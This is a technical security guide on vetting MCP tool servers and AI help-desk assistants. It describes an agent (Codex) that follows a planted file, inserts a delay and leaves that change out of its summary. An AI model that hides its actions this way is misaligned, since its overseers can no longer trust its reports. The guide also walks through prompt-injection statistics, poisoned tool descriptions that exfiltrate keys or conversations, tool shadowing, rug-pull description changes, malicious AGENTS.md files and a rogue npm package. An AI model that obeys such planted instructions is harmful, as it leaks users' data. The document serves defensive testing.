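$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. An attacker could make 100 attempts by submitting a few tickets a day for a month.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chance of success on the next. This assumption can fail, making the formula's estimate too high or too low. Suppose the 1% is an average over many companies, and one company in a hundred always falls for the attack while the others never do. The chance of succeeding against a randomly chosen company would then still be 1% after 100 attempts. Real differences between companies are less extreme, but they still make repeated attempts less productive than the formula predicts.

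Older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate is 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would give about 38% for ten and 99% for 100. (It is a coincidence that 63% also appears in the calculation above.)

An attacker who learns from failure pushes the other way. Chen and colleagues' results include examples of both effects:

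| Model | Success with the original injection | Prediction for 64 independent attempts | Success within 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |

Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.5 against an attacker who kept trying, although GPT-5.5 looked better in the first column of results. The formula therefore helps explain why a small rate can matter, but it can't replace a test with repeated, adaptive attempts.

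### What a test with no successes shows

Suppose a company tries 300 planted tickets and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, the assessor asks which success rate $p$ would produce 300 failures in a row only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials quickly gives the same answer. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded, this gives an upper limit of about 2.3% of scenarios.

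An assistant that resists planted instructions in all 300 trials could still follow them 1% of the time, which would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To show with the same confidence that the chance over 100 attempts is no more than 1%, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, because the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 0.01%.

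The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Repeating one ticket 300 times measures how often that ticket works, but gives almost no information about a ticket with different wording. In the Gemini results, the weaker swarms failed in all 100 scenarios, which would have given an upper limit of about 3%. That limit was valid for those swarms, but the stronger swarm then succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

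### How this differs from testing a server for a bug

To test whether a file server checks paths, a tester can request a file outside the permitted folder. If the server returns the file, it has a flaw, and the same request will normally work every time. After the developer adds the missing check, the tester repeats the request to confirm that the server rejects it. Some server bugs depend on timing and appear only occasionally, but most ordinary flaws in tool servers are repeatable.

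A single server test also covers only the input that the tester sent, but someone can read the path check and work out how it will handle every other path. Nobody can yet predict a model's response to every possible ticket by reading its parameters.

The same ticket can also produce different tool calls on different runs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore uses a measure that counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in a set number of separate attempts. Someone testing the help desk should likewise run each planted ticket many times. One success shows that the route exists. If the same ticket fails after a change to the assistant's instructions, that could be luck, and even a real improvement may not extend to other wordings.

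The success rate depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The company should test the help-desk assistant with its actual tools and instructions, and record the model version, the attacker's method, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. It should repeat the test whenever any of these change, even if the provider has updated the model and the company's own code is the same.

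## Vetting tools and the text that describes them

Test results for an assistant can also go out of date when someone else changes a tool server. At the help desk, a vendor operates the ticket server, and the company runs the database server itself, using a package that a stranger wrote. Companies have long had to decide which outside software to trust, and much of what they have learned applies to both servers.

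### What tool servers share with other packages

Developers often get local tool servers from public package registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, including attackers, who may give a harmful package a look-alike name or add harmful code to an update of a package that people already use.

Developers can pin a package to an exact version so that updates don't arrive unnoticed. A cryptographic signature shows who published a version and that nobody has altered it since. Reviewers can read the code, or at least the lines that changed since the last version.

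The package `postmark-mcp` is a good test of these defences. Koi, the security firm that discovered the problem, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. It kept the code for its own MCP server on GitHub but says it had not published the server on npm, so the name was still free there. A developer copied the official code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

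The model generated an ordinary call to send an email, and the server's code then added the extra recipient. This involved no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented it.

Koi stresses that the tool worked properly for 15 versions and warns that such a package can be legitimate for months. But according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions were all released within two days, so a reviewer should check how long a package has existed rather than count its versions.

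The damage is also uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that a fifth were in active use. Paubox counted 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Some of those may have been of clean versions or by automated systems, so Koi's estimate of organisations looks high. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but that doesn't remove copies people have already installed.

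Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept the extra line out, but the company would still have been using an impostor's package. A signature would have correctly identified the developer, but that helps only if someone checks whether the developer works for Postmark. Limiting the server's network access to Postmark's own service probably wouldn't have helped, because the copy went out as part of a normal email. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen one new line containing an unfamiliar address. The easiest check was to look at Postmark's documentation, which lists its official tools.

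As with any cloud service, the company can't pin or read the ticket server's code, because it runs on the vendor's machines and the vendor can replace it at any time.

### A description can do harm without malicious code

Because a tool's description is part of the model's context, its author can influence the model before anyone has called the tool.

Invariant Labs published a small demonstration server with a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers and also accepts a piece of text. In the tool's description, the researchers instructed the model to read private files on the user's computer, including login keys, and pass their contents as that text. The server's code never opens a file, so a reviewer would have to read the description to learn where the text comes from.

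An attacker can also write the instruction so that it takes effect only after a trigger. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool description that has no visible effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the attacker. The trigger could instead be the appearance of valuable data in the conversation, such as an API key. A tester who never produces the trigger would see a tool that works normally.

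The instructions can also concern a different server's tools, an attack researchers call tool shadowing. In another of Invariant Labs' experiments, a malicious server's tool description makes the agent send every email to the attacker, even though the `send_email` tool belongs to a trusted server. At the help desk, the operator of a calendar server could write in a tool description that support replies must also go to an archive address. The model might then add that address to its `send_reply` calls. The calendar server would receive no call, so its logs would be empty, and a code review of both servers would find nothing wrong. Allowing replies only to the ticket's author would stop this attack.

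Similar names are a bigger problem for tools than for ordinary packages, because a person can confuse two packages when installing them, but a model chooses between tools again at every step. If the calendar server also offers a tool called `send_reply`, and the host doesn't add each server's name to its tool names, the model may send Dana's reply to the wrong company.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

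The NSA's WhatsApp case comes from Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The attack combines tool shadowing with a change after approval. The trusted WhatsApp server has tools for listing chats and sending messages, while the malicious server's only tool returns a fact of the day.

Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes the attack step by step. When the user installs the trivia server, its tool description is harmless, so the user approves the tool. Later the server changes the description to include instructions about the WhatsApp tools. The model follows them and sends the user's message history to the attacker, disguised as a normal WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects messages from people between the sender and the recipient, and here the user's own account sends them to the attacker.

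Security researchers call this kind of change a rug pull. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP, explains that the client doesn't prompt the user again because the user has already approved the server. Phones prompt the user again when an app wants a new permission, but that wouldn't help here because the trivia server changes only its text and never gains access to anything.

PolicyLayer separates this from a change in what a tool does while its description stays the same. The two need different checks:

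| Case | What changed | Would pinning the package stop it? | Would comparing tool descriptions reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | The code | Yes, at a version before 1.0.16 | No |
| WhatsApp, local server containing both descriptions from the start | The description | No | Yes |
| WhatsApp, remote server | The description | There is no package to pin | Yes |

To compare descriptions reliably, a host can save a hash of each tool's definition when someone approves it, then recalculate the hash whenever it fetches the tool list. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the text, and in practice any edit produces a different one. Huang and colleagues also recommend signing definitions so that nobody can alter them without registering the tool again. That would prevent unnoticed edits, but an attacker can still sign a poisoned description.

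### How seven clients handled poisoned descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients against poisoned tool descriptions in November 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They connected each client to a malicious server on their own machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They used four different descriptions to try to make the assistant read private files, log every tool call, create a link that hid its destination, and download and run a script.

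| Client | Read private files | Log tool calls | Create a disguised link | Run a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

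Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 7 were partial (the attack went ahead with warnings or limits) and 5 were unsafe (the attack succeeded without detection).

Many of the safe results are weak evidence about the clients. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue passed the file-reading test because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to read the files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where they couldn't create a clickable link. Five of the seven clients sent tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly.

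Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, since one model gave different results in different clients. Their test conditions weaken this argument because the clients ran different models. Cursor used several models on its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Only Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5 alone, and none of them had an unsafe result. Cursor's failures could be due to the client, the models or both.

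The script test is even harder to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed", which suggests that a tester asked them to and that the description alone wasn't enough. Both also rejected web addresses with obviously suspicious names.

The table gives one verdict for each combination, not a success rate, and its models are now about a year old. MCPTox, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues cite, used 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 live servers. Attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and the highest refusal rate of any model was below 3%. The models in MCPTox are also out of date, so a company should run its own test. It can build a tool whose description contains an instruction to add a harmless code word to calls to other tools, then count how often the word appears.

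### Servers that change behind the same name

To measure how often servers change, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the whole public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry is a directory where anyone can publish a server, and it contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next.

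| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| New wording in the description | 36.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while the wording or destination changes. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a description counts, so the 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a reworded description, but these descriptions are of whole servers in the directory, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to count changes like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

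The 4.2% figure is more worrying. It covers 370 servers whose registry entry kept its name but pointed to a new host. Kraishan expects most were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a move from a takeover. Kraishan therefore recommends that clients remember the host they first connected to and alert the user if it changes.

Of the servers that changed, half did so on the day they were published and three-quarters within about a week, probably because developers were correcting mistakes. A company that waits a week or two before reviewing a new server will usually see a more settled version. A company that waited would also have avoided `postmark-mcp`, which turned malicious on its third day and was listed in OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) by 26 September.

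Silent changes may also be a warning sign of other flaws. Servers with at least one silent change had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's automated source-code scan. Kraishan thinks both may reflect immature development practices, and doesn't claim that the changes cause the flaws.

Popularity is a less useful sign. A project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings, although popular servers did somewhat better after Kraishan accounted for size and age. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a flaw in Context7, a server with about 50,000 stars that supplies coding assistants with documentation for software libraries. Context7 let anyone who registered a library add instructions for assistants, and delivered them unfiltered. Researchers at Noma Labs used this to make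 an assistant send out files of secrets and then delete local files. The operator fixed the flaw within five days, and there is no evidence that attackers used it. Someone vetting Context7 would have found an honest operator, a genuine package and harmless tool descriptions.

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers, whereas automated checks by Hasan and colleagues flagged 5.5% of their servers and Padilla's flagged 11%. But Kraishan's scanner could look for poisoning only in the tool definitions it extracted, which came from 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. It searched for overt wording like that in published demonstrations, and without real examples in the sample, Kraishan couldn't measure how many cases it misses. The result suggests that crude copies of those demonstrations are rare in the registry, but carefully worded poisoning could still be present.

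### Attacks that start before the model reads anything

A reviewer normally has to connect to a server to read its tool descriptions, and connecting can itself be dangerous. Shen and colleagues describe one such flaw in `mcp-remote`, CVE-2025-6514.

Some AI applications can only launch local servers, so people use `mcp-remote` to reach remote ones. The application starts `mcp-remote` like a local server, and it relays messages to the remote server. If the remote server requires a login, `mcp-remote` opens that server's login page in the user's browser. It passed the page's address to the operating system without checking it properly, so a malicious server could use the address to run a command.

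The login happens before the client receives any tool definitions, so a reviewer who connected to inspect them would already have been exposed. Updating `mcp-remote` fixes this flaw but not similar ones in other clients. Huang and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Wang, who also used the login exchange to run code and read files on the client's machine.

Local servers pose the same problem in a simpler form, because the client has to run the program before it can list the tools. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports how Adversa AI exploited this in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. When a developer opens a project folder that contains a tool server's configuration file, the coding tool asks whether to trust the folder, with "yes" selected by default. If the developer presses Enter, the server starts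 with the developer's permissions, before the model has done anything.

Only Gemini CLI's prompt named the servers that would start. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned about MCP and let the developer trust the folder with MCP switched off, but Anthropic removed that option. When Claude Code runs on an automated build server, no prompt appears. An outsider could then propose a change that contains a file defining an MCP server, and that MCP server would start with access to any credentials the build server can reach.

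### Instruction files that make an agent add a server

A coding agent can also connect a malicious server by itself. The security firm Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that it had found a malicious `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Developers put files with this name in their projects to give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the tests. This one targeted OpenAI's agent, Codex. Forever's software stopped the customer's agent as it tried to install a malicious npm package, `function-color`.

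The researchers then reproduced the attack. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and because the file is only text, operating systems don't ask for approval as they would for a program. When someone opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, Codex first added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, started the attacker's server.

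The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex refused a short request to install a package but followed the planted file, which was long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there.

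Claude Code was harder to mislead. In a similar file, the researchers instructed it to route its requests to Anthropic through a server they controlled, and it did so about half the time. The requests contained the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account.

These rates come from Forever, a company that sells monitoring for agents, and most of its tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package. Forever found one such file on one customer's computer, so it is unclear how often attackers use the method. But the conditions for it are common. About half of Forever's customers ran a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

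Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instructions is working as intended. This seems too generous. An agent has to read project instructions, but it doesn't need the ability to add servers to its own computer-wide settings. The developers could require a person to make that change outside the agent.

An attack can also go in the opposite direction, with malicious code planting text for the agent to follow. In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, researchers built a software library that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote its own `AGENTS.md`. Codex followed the file, inserted a five-minute delay into the user's program, and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, since a malicious library can already run code. That is true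 of the immediate damage, but because the agent itself writes the harmful change, someone tracing it may not suspect the library.

### An order of checks

The checks below start with those that don't require running or contacting the server.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm on the service's own website that it publishes this server | `postmark-mcp` | Honest publishers who change or lose control of their account, and other people's text, as with Context7 |
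| 2. For a local server, pin the exact version and read its code | The extra line in version 1.0.16 | Remote servers, and instructions outside the code |
| 3. Connect first from a disposable machine with no real credentials | The damage from `mcp-remote` | Servers that behave well until later |
| 4. Read every tool definition in full, looking for mentions of files, recipients or other tools | The `add` tool | Instructions worded like ordinary guidance, and anything in tool results |
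| 5. Run typical tasks with and without the new server, and compare the calls to other servers | The calendar server's archive address | Trigger phrases and instructions that rarely work |
| 6. Save the server's host and a hash of each definition, and block the server if either changes | The WhatsApp change | New behaviour behind the same definition |
| 7. Regularly compare the servers in each agent's settings with an approved list | "Project tools" | Damage done before the comparison |

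After an update to a local server, a reviewer should read the changed code and repeat checks 3 to 5 before changing the pinned version. A remote server may change without notice, so an alert from check 6 may be the only sign of an update. If the definitions stay the same, check 6 won't raise an alert, and the company depends on the vendor and on limits to what the assistant can do.

If the host blocks a server after every edit, even a spelling correction made overnight by the ticket vendor will stop the assistant from answering customers until someone has read the new description. The host could instead keep giving the model the approved description while the new one waits for review. The help desk would then keep working unless the vendor had also changed the arguments the tool accepts.

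## Deciding whose authority a call carries and recording it

A server that passes vetting still has to authenticate each caller, check what that caller may do (authorisation), and keep an auditable record. Web developers have standard methods for all three. The authentication methods work on tool servers almost unchanged, but those for authorisation and record-keeping need additions.

### How a client gets a token

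Suppose an employee connects the assistant to the vendor's ticket server for the first time, and the server uses OAuth. The client opens the login page of the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the ticket server. The employee logs in and approves the connection, and the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a single-use authorisation code. The client exchanges the code for an access token. Since at least June 2025, the Model Context Protocol specification has required clients to include this token in every HTTP request.

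The token is a bearer token, so the server accepts it from anyone who presents it. Most of the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore aim to prevent theft. For example, clients must use PKCE, which protects the authorisation code. The client generates a secret, sends a hash of it when the login starts, and reveals the secret only when it redeems the code for a token. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret.

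The NSA complained in May 2026 that MCP did not mandate rules for expiring and replacing tokens. The July text still only recommends short-lived access tokens, but it requires authorisation servers to keep replacing refresh tokens (the longer-lived credentials used to obtain new access tokens) for client applications that can't store their own secret securely.

All of this is optional under the Model Context Protocol specification. A server can operate without authorisation, and a local server that uses standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead of using OAuth. The help desk's database server takes a database password from its environment when it starts and uses it for every call.

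### Why a token should work on only one server

Suppose the ticket server and a calendar server both trust the company's login service. The calendar server's operator receives a valid token with every call from the assistant. If the ticket server checks only who issued a token and whether it has expired, the operator can copy the token and read tickets as the employee.

To prevent this, the client names the intended server when it requests a token, and the authorisation server records that name in the token as its audience. The ticket server must reject any token meant for another server. An assessor can test this by presenting the ticket server with a valid token for the calendar server. One test is usually enough because the check is ordinary code. Gupta's *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates this rule to the June 2025 revision.

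A related mistake is token passthrough. For example, the ticket server's developer might have it forward the employee's token to another service that sends its emails. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids this, and the protocol's official security guide, *Security Best Practices*, explains why. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it on the others. The email service's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. The ticket server should instead obtain a separate token for the email service.

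This rule was hard to follow in practice. The developer peteski22 (2025) pointed out in *MCP's Identity Crisis* that the June 2025 specification forbade passthrough but gave servers no standard way to authenticate to the next service, so even official implementations broke the rule. The current version says a server may act as an OAuth client of that service. The server then has to run a second login for each user, and connecting the two logins incorrectly creates a different flaw.

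### The OAuth proxy flaw, step by step

The official guide calls a tool server that connects AI applications to someone else's service a proxy. Suppose a proxy gives applications access to a file-storage service. The flaw requires four conditions:

- The storage service knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, whichever application is using it.
- Any application can register itself with the proxy and choose the web address that will receive its authorisation codes.
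- The storage service remembers a user's consent in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask for its own consent for each application.

An attack then goes like this:

1. The employee connects an honest application through the proxy. The storage service asks whether to give the proxy access, the employee agrees, and the browser stores the cookie.
2. The attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives an address they control.
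3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for the new application.
4. The employee clicks the link. The storage service finds the cookie for the proxy's client ID and skips the consent screen.
5. The storage service sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a storage token as usual.
6. The proxy creates its own code for the application that started the login and sends it to the attacker's address.
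7. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the proxy as the employee.

Checking the token's audience doesn't help, because the proxy issued the token for itself. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker's application started the login and has the secret.

The proxy can prevent this by showing its own consent page before it forwards anyone to the storage service. The page has to name the application, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The proxy also uses a cookie to confirm that the browser finishing a login is the one that started it. It has to set this cookie after the employee approves, because otherwise an attacker can bypass the consent page.

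The July 2026 revision deprecated the self-registration in step 2. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, self-registration continues to work for now, so existing proxies still need the consent page. In the replacement method, an application identifies itself with a web address that its developer controls. This doesn't fully prevent impersonation on a laptop, because a malicious program there can claim a legitimate application's address and receive the code in its place.

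The guide calls this proxy flaw the "confused deputy problem". People also use that name for attacks like ticket 4190, which need largely different fixes. In the proxy flaw, no model reads anything, the attacker gets a token, and a code change fixes the problem. The attacker who wrote ticket 4190 never gets a token, and the attack could work even if every consent screen in the help-desk setup were correct. An assessor who reads that a vendor has fixed its confused deputy problem should ask which of these flaws the vendor fixed.

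### A valid token doesn't establish intent

When the model sends Dana's record to the author of ticket 4190, the token is genuine and was issued for the ticket server. It shows that the employee's assistant made the connection, but it has no field for whose words led to the call. WorkOS, which sells login services, notes that the specification also leaves each developer to decide whether a caller with a valid token may run a particular tool.

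The company can give the assistant authority in three ways:

| Authority | Lookup of Dana's record for ticket 4190 | Request for a record the employee may not see | What a thief of the credential could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the server also checks the employee's rights | Every customer |
| The employee's full rights | Succeeds | Fails | Everything the employee can reach |
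| Rights for one ticket | Fails | Fails | One customer's record, until the credential expires |

The database server logs in with a shared service account, which is the easiest option to set up. Switching to the employee's own rights would let the assistant see only what that employee may see. This change wouldn't stop ticket 4190, because support staff may look up any customer.

OAuth can partly narrow a token's rights through scopes, which are named permissions attached to the token. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes. When the assistant first tries something more sensitive, the server rejects the call and names the extra scope the call requires. But if a server's first reply names no scope, clients ask for every scope the server publishes, so the approach works only if developers name scopes precisely or publish a short list.

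Scopes also accumulate, because a client that needs another permission should request it together with all the earlier ones. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as useful for long-running tasks. At the help desk, an assistant that gained permission to issue a refund for one ticket would still have it for the next ticket, whose text could be hostile. The host can avoid this by discarding the token after each ticket.

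Even a narrow scope usually covers a kind of operation, such as reading customer records, rather than a single customer's record. To limit rights to one ticket, the company would have to build its own mechanism. When the employee types "Please deal with ticket 4190," ordinary code in the host could look up who sent the ticket and request a credential for that customer's record alone. This has to happen before the model reads the ticket, or the planted text could influence which record the credential covers. The database then has to enforce the limit.

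Because the database server takes its credential from its environment, the host would also have to start a new copy of the server for each ticket and keep other work away from it, since the Model Context Protocol specification lets clients mix unrelated requests on one connection. When a customer writes from an unfamiliar address, an employee would have to widen the credential by hand. This is a fair amount of work, so this approach makes most sense for data that would do serious harm if it leaked.

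### Asana and the separation of customers

Asana's May 2025 flaw is a classic authorisation failure on a shared server. The Coalition for Secure AI describes it as a flaw in tenant isolation, which should stop customers from reaching each other's data.

The usual way to keep customers' data separate is to take the customer's identity from the verified token and apply it to every lookup. Developers tend to remember this for database queries but forget it elsewhere. For example, if a server caches an answer under the question alone, the next organisation to ask the same question gets the first one's data. The Coalition doesn't say which check failed at Asana.

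The July revision makes caching more common, so it is worth checking. Servers must now label tool lists and the resources they return as "public" or "private", and according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the label controls whether a shared gateway may keep a copy. A developer who mistakenly labels a customer's document "public" could cause a leak between organisations even if the server's own queries are correct. An assessor can test for this by making the same requests from accounts at two test organisations and comparing the responses.

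### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision removed sessions, so the session advice from the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI now applies only to servers that use an older version.

The session identifier used to be in a message header that the model never received. The handle that replaces it, such as a shopping-basket number, passes through the model's context. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the handle is a credential and that prompt injection can now give an attacker a valid one. Backslash Security similarly warns that anyone who has the handle can gain access.

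They are right that the handle is easier to steal. A planted ticket could contain instructions for the assistant to include the handle in a reply, which wouldn't have worked with a session identifier. What an attacker can do with a stolen handle depends on the server. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, states that "Possession is not authorization" and that a server with authentication should check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. The official guide also forbids treating possession as authentication. If the server follows this rule, an attacker logged in under a different account can't use a stolen handle. If the server has no authentication, the handle is the only credential, and Kale's headline is accurate. Alexander recommends that such servers make handles impossible to guess and let them expire.

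The protocol can't enforce this, because it treats a handle as an ordinary string. An assessor should create something as one user and try to open it as another, as they would with invoice numbers on a billing website. A server that passes this test can still allow mix-ups between handles belonging to the same user. If an employee has draft replies open for two customers, planted text might lead the model to use the wrong draft's handle, and the ownership check would pass because both drafts belong to that employee.

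Sessions weren't very safe either. Alexander reports that MCP's official Python development kit looked up a session by its identifier without checking that the caller had created it, so any other logged-in user with a leaked identifier could take it over. Few servers seem to have relied on sessions anyway. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source repositories, classified by a language model, 90% didn't use the session identifier in their own code. About 0.5% tied login data to it, and their developers need to review that code carefully. Akamai credits the revision with ending session hijacking at the protocol level but adds that developers now have to build the important boundaries themselves.

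Some of the smaller changes also affect security:

- **Confirmations.** When a server needs an answer in the middle of a call, it gives the client a record of its progress, and the client returns the record with the answer. In an example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) preview of the revision, this record is encoded but readable text that lists three files to delete. A dishonest client could edit the list, much as a buyer might edit the price in a web form, so the server should sign the record or check the caller's rights to each file again.
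- **Long-running tasks.** The maintainers removed the command for listing tasks because a server without sessions couldn't safely tell whose tasks to list. Servers still have to check who owns a task before they return its result.
- **Interfaces.** Servers can now supply small web pages for the host to display. Kale warns that attackers could use tools to plant scripts in these pages, which is ordinary stored cross-site scripting. The host displays the page in a sandbox, which limits the damage, but the server's developer should still encode stored text.
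- **Login replies.** An attacker who runs one authorisation server may be able to make a client send it a code from an honest one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends its secret to the attacker along with the code. Clients now have to check the issuer's name in the reply, but honest authorisation servers are only advised to include it, and the check does nothing if it is missing.

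A gateway can also use the tool name in the header to block all calls to a tool such as `send_reply`, but it cannot tell from the name whether a reply contains another customer's record.

### What an ordinary log shows of ticket 4190

An investigator who starts with the usual logs for ticket 4190 would find something like this:

| Time | Source | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Ticket server | The employee | `read_ticket`, successful |
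| 10:02:14 | Customer database | Help-desk service account | One customer record read |
| 10:02:19 | Ticket server | The employee | `send_reply`, successful |

Dana's legitimate ticket, number 4182, would produce the same three entries with different timestamps. The middle entry comes from the database, because a local tool server that uses standard input and output has no web access log. That entry records only the shared account, so the investigator would have to match it to an employee by its timestamp, which is unreliable if several people are using the assistant.

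The NSA found that many MCP implementations log little or nothing. It recommends logs that show a traceable sequence of actions and help detect malformed requests, failed authorisation and breaches of role limits. A good sequence would help with ticket 4190, but none of those problems appear in it because every request is well formed and permitted.

### Fields that would reveal the attack

More detailed records for the two tickets might look like this:

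| Field | Ticket 4182 | Ticket 4190 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | "Please deal with ticket 4182" | "Please deal with ticket 4190" |
| Address in `query_customers` | dana@example.com | dana@example.com |
| Context sources before that call | A ticket from dana@example.com | A ticket from a different address |
| Tool definitions | Same hashes as when approved | Same hashes as when approved |
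| Recipient of the reply | The ticket's author | The ticket's author |
| Approval | Employee approved the reply | Employee approved the reply |

The lookup is identical in both cases. It looks suspicious only when read alongside the context sources, which are the documents, tool results and messages the model had received when it generated the call. The host has to record these sources because neither server has them.

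The tool definitions would matter more if the calendar server's operator had added an instruction to the calendar tool's definition to copy support replies to an archive address. The tickets would then contain nothing unusual, but the definition's hash would differ from the approved one. Saving the text of each definition along with its hash lets an investigator read what the model was given that day, even if the operator has since changed it back.

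An approval entry is useful only if it records what the employee saw. "Send reply to ticket 4190?" gives them little to judge, whereas a prompt that named Dana might have made them stop. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly recommends that servers return a readable name, such as "Production", with each handle's identifier so that both the log and the approval prompt can include it.

The host can attach a trace identifier to each call so that log entries from different systems can be connected. The July revision standardises the field names for this, and the Model Context Protocol preview describes following a single tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. Some developers used to group log entries by session identifier, but Alexander notes that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so each entry was in its own group. The trace will stop at the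 ticket vendor unless the vendor keeps the identifier and shares its logs.

These records show what the model had read, but they can't prove which sentence caused a call. An investigator can estimate the suspicious paragraph's effect by running the task repeatedly in a test copy, with and without the paragraph, and comparing how often the model looks up Dana.

More detailed logs also create risks. They shouldn't contain tokens, which an attacker who reads the log could use. A token's identifier is enough. Customers' messages need restricted access and a deletion date. The log will also contain the planted text, so an investigator who searches it with an AI model should choose one that has no access to tools.

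### Containing an attack that has no patch

If an attacker had exploited the path flaws in Anthropic's Git server, the company would install the fixed version, search its logs for paths outside the permitted folder and replace any keys the attacker might have read. After ticket 4190, the company has no fixed version to install, and changing the database password or the employee's login wouldn't help much because the attacker never had them.

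The company should first break the route by turning off `query_customers` for the assistant or having people send the replies. It may also need to revoke the assistant's credentials to stop tasks that are already running. How much work this interrupts depends on the earlier choice of authority, because revoking a shared account stops the whole help desk, while revoking a credential for one ticket affects only that ticket.

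Next, someone has to remove the planted text from everywhere the model might read it again. The ticket is still in the queue, and the next employee who asks about it could set off the same attack. Saved conversations may also contain the text and are easier to miss. Alexander points out that reopening a saved chat puts its handles back into the model's context, and it does the same with any planted text. The investigator should also search for similar tickets, although an attacker could have worded them differently.

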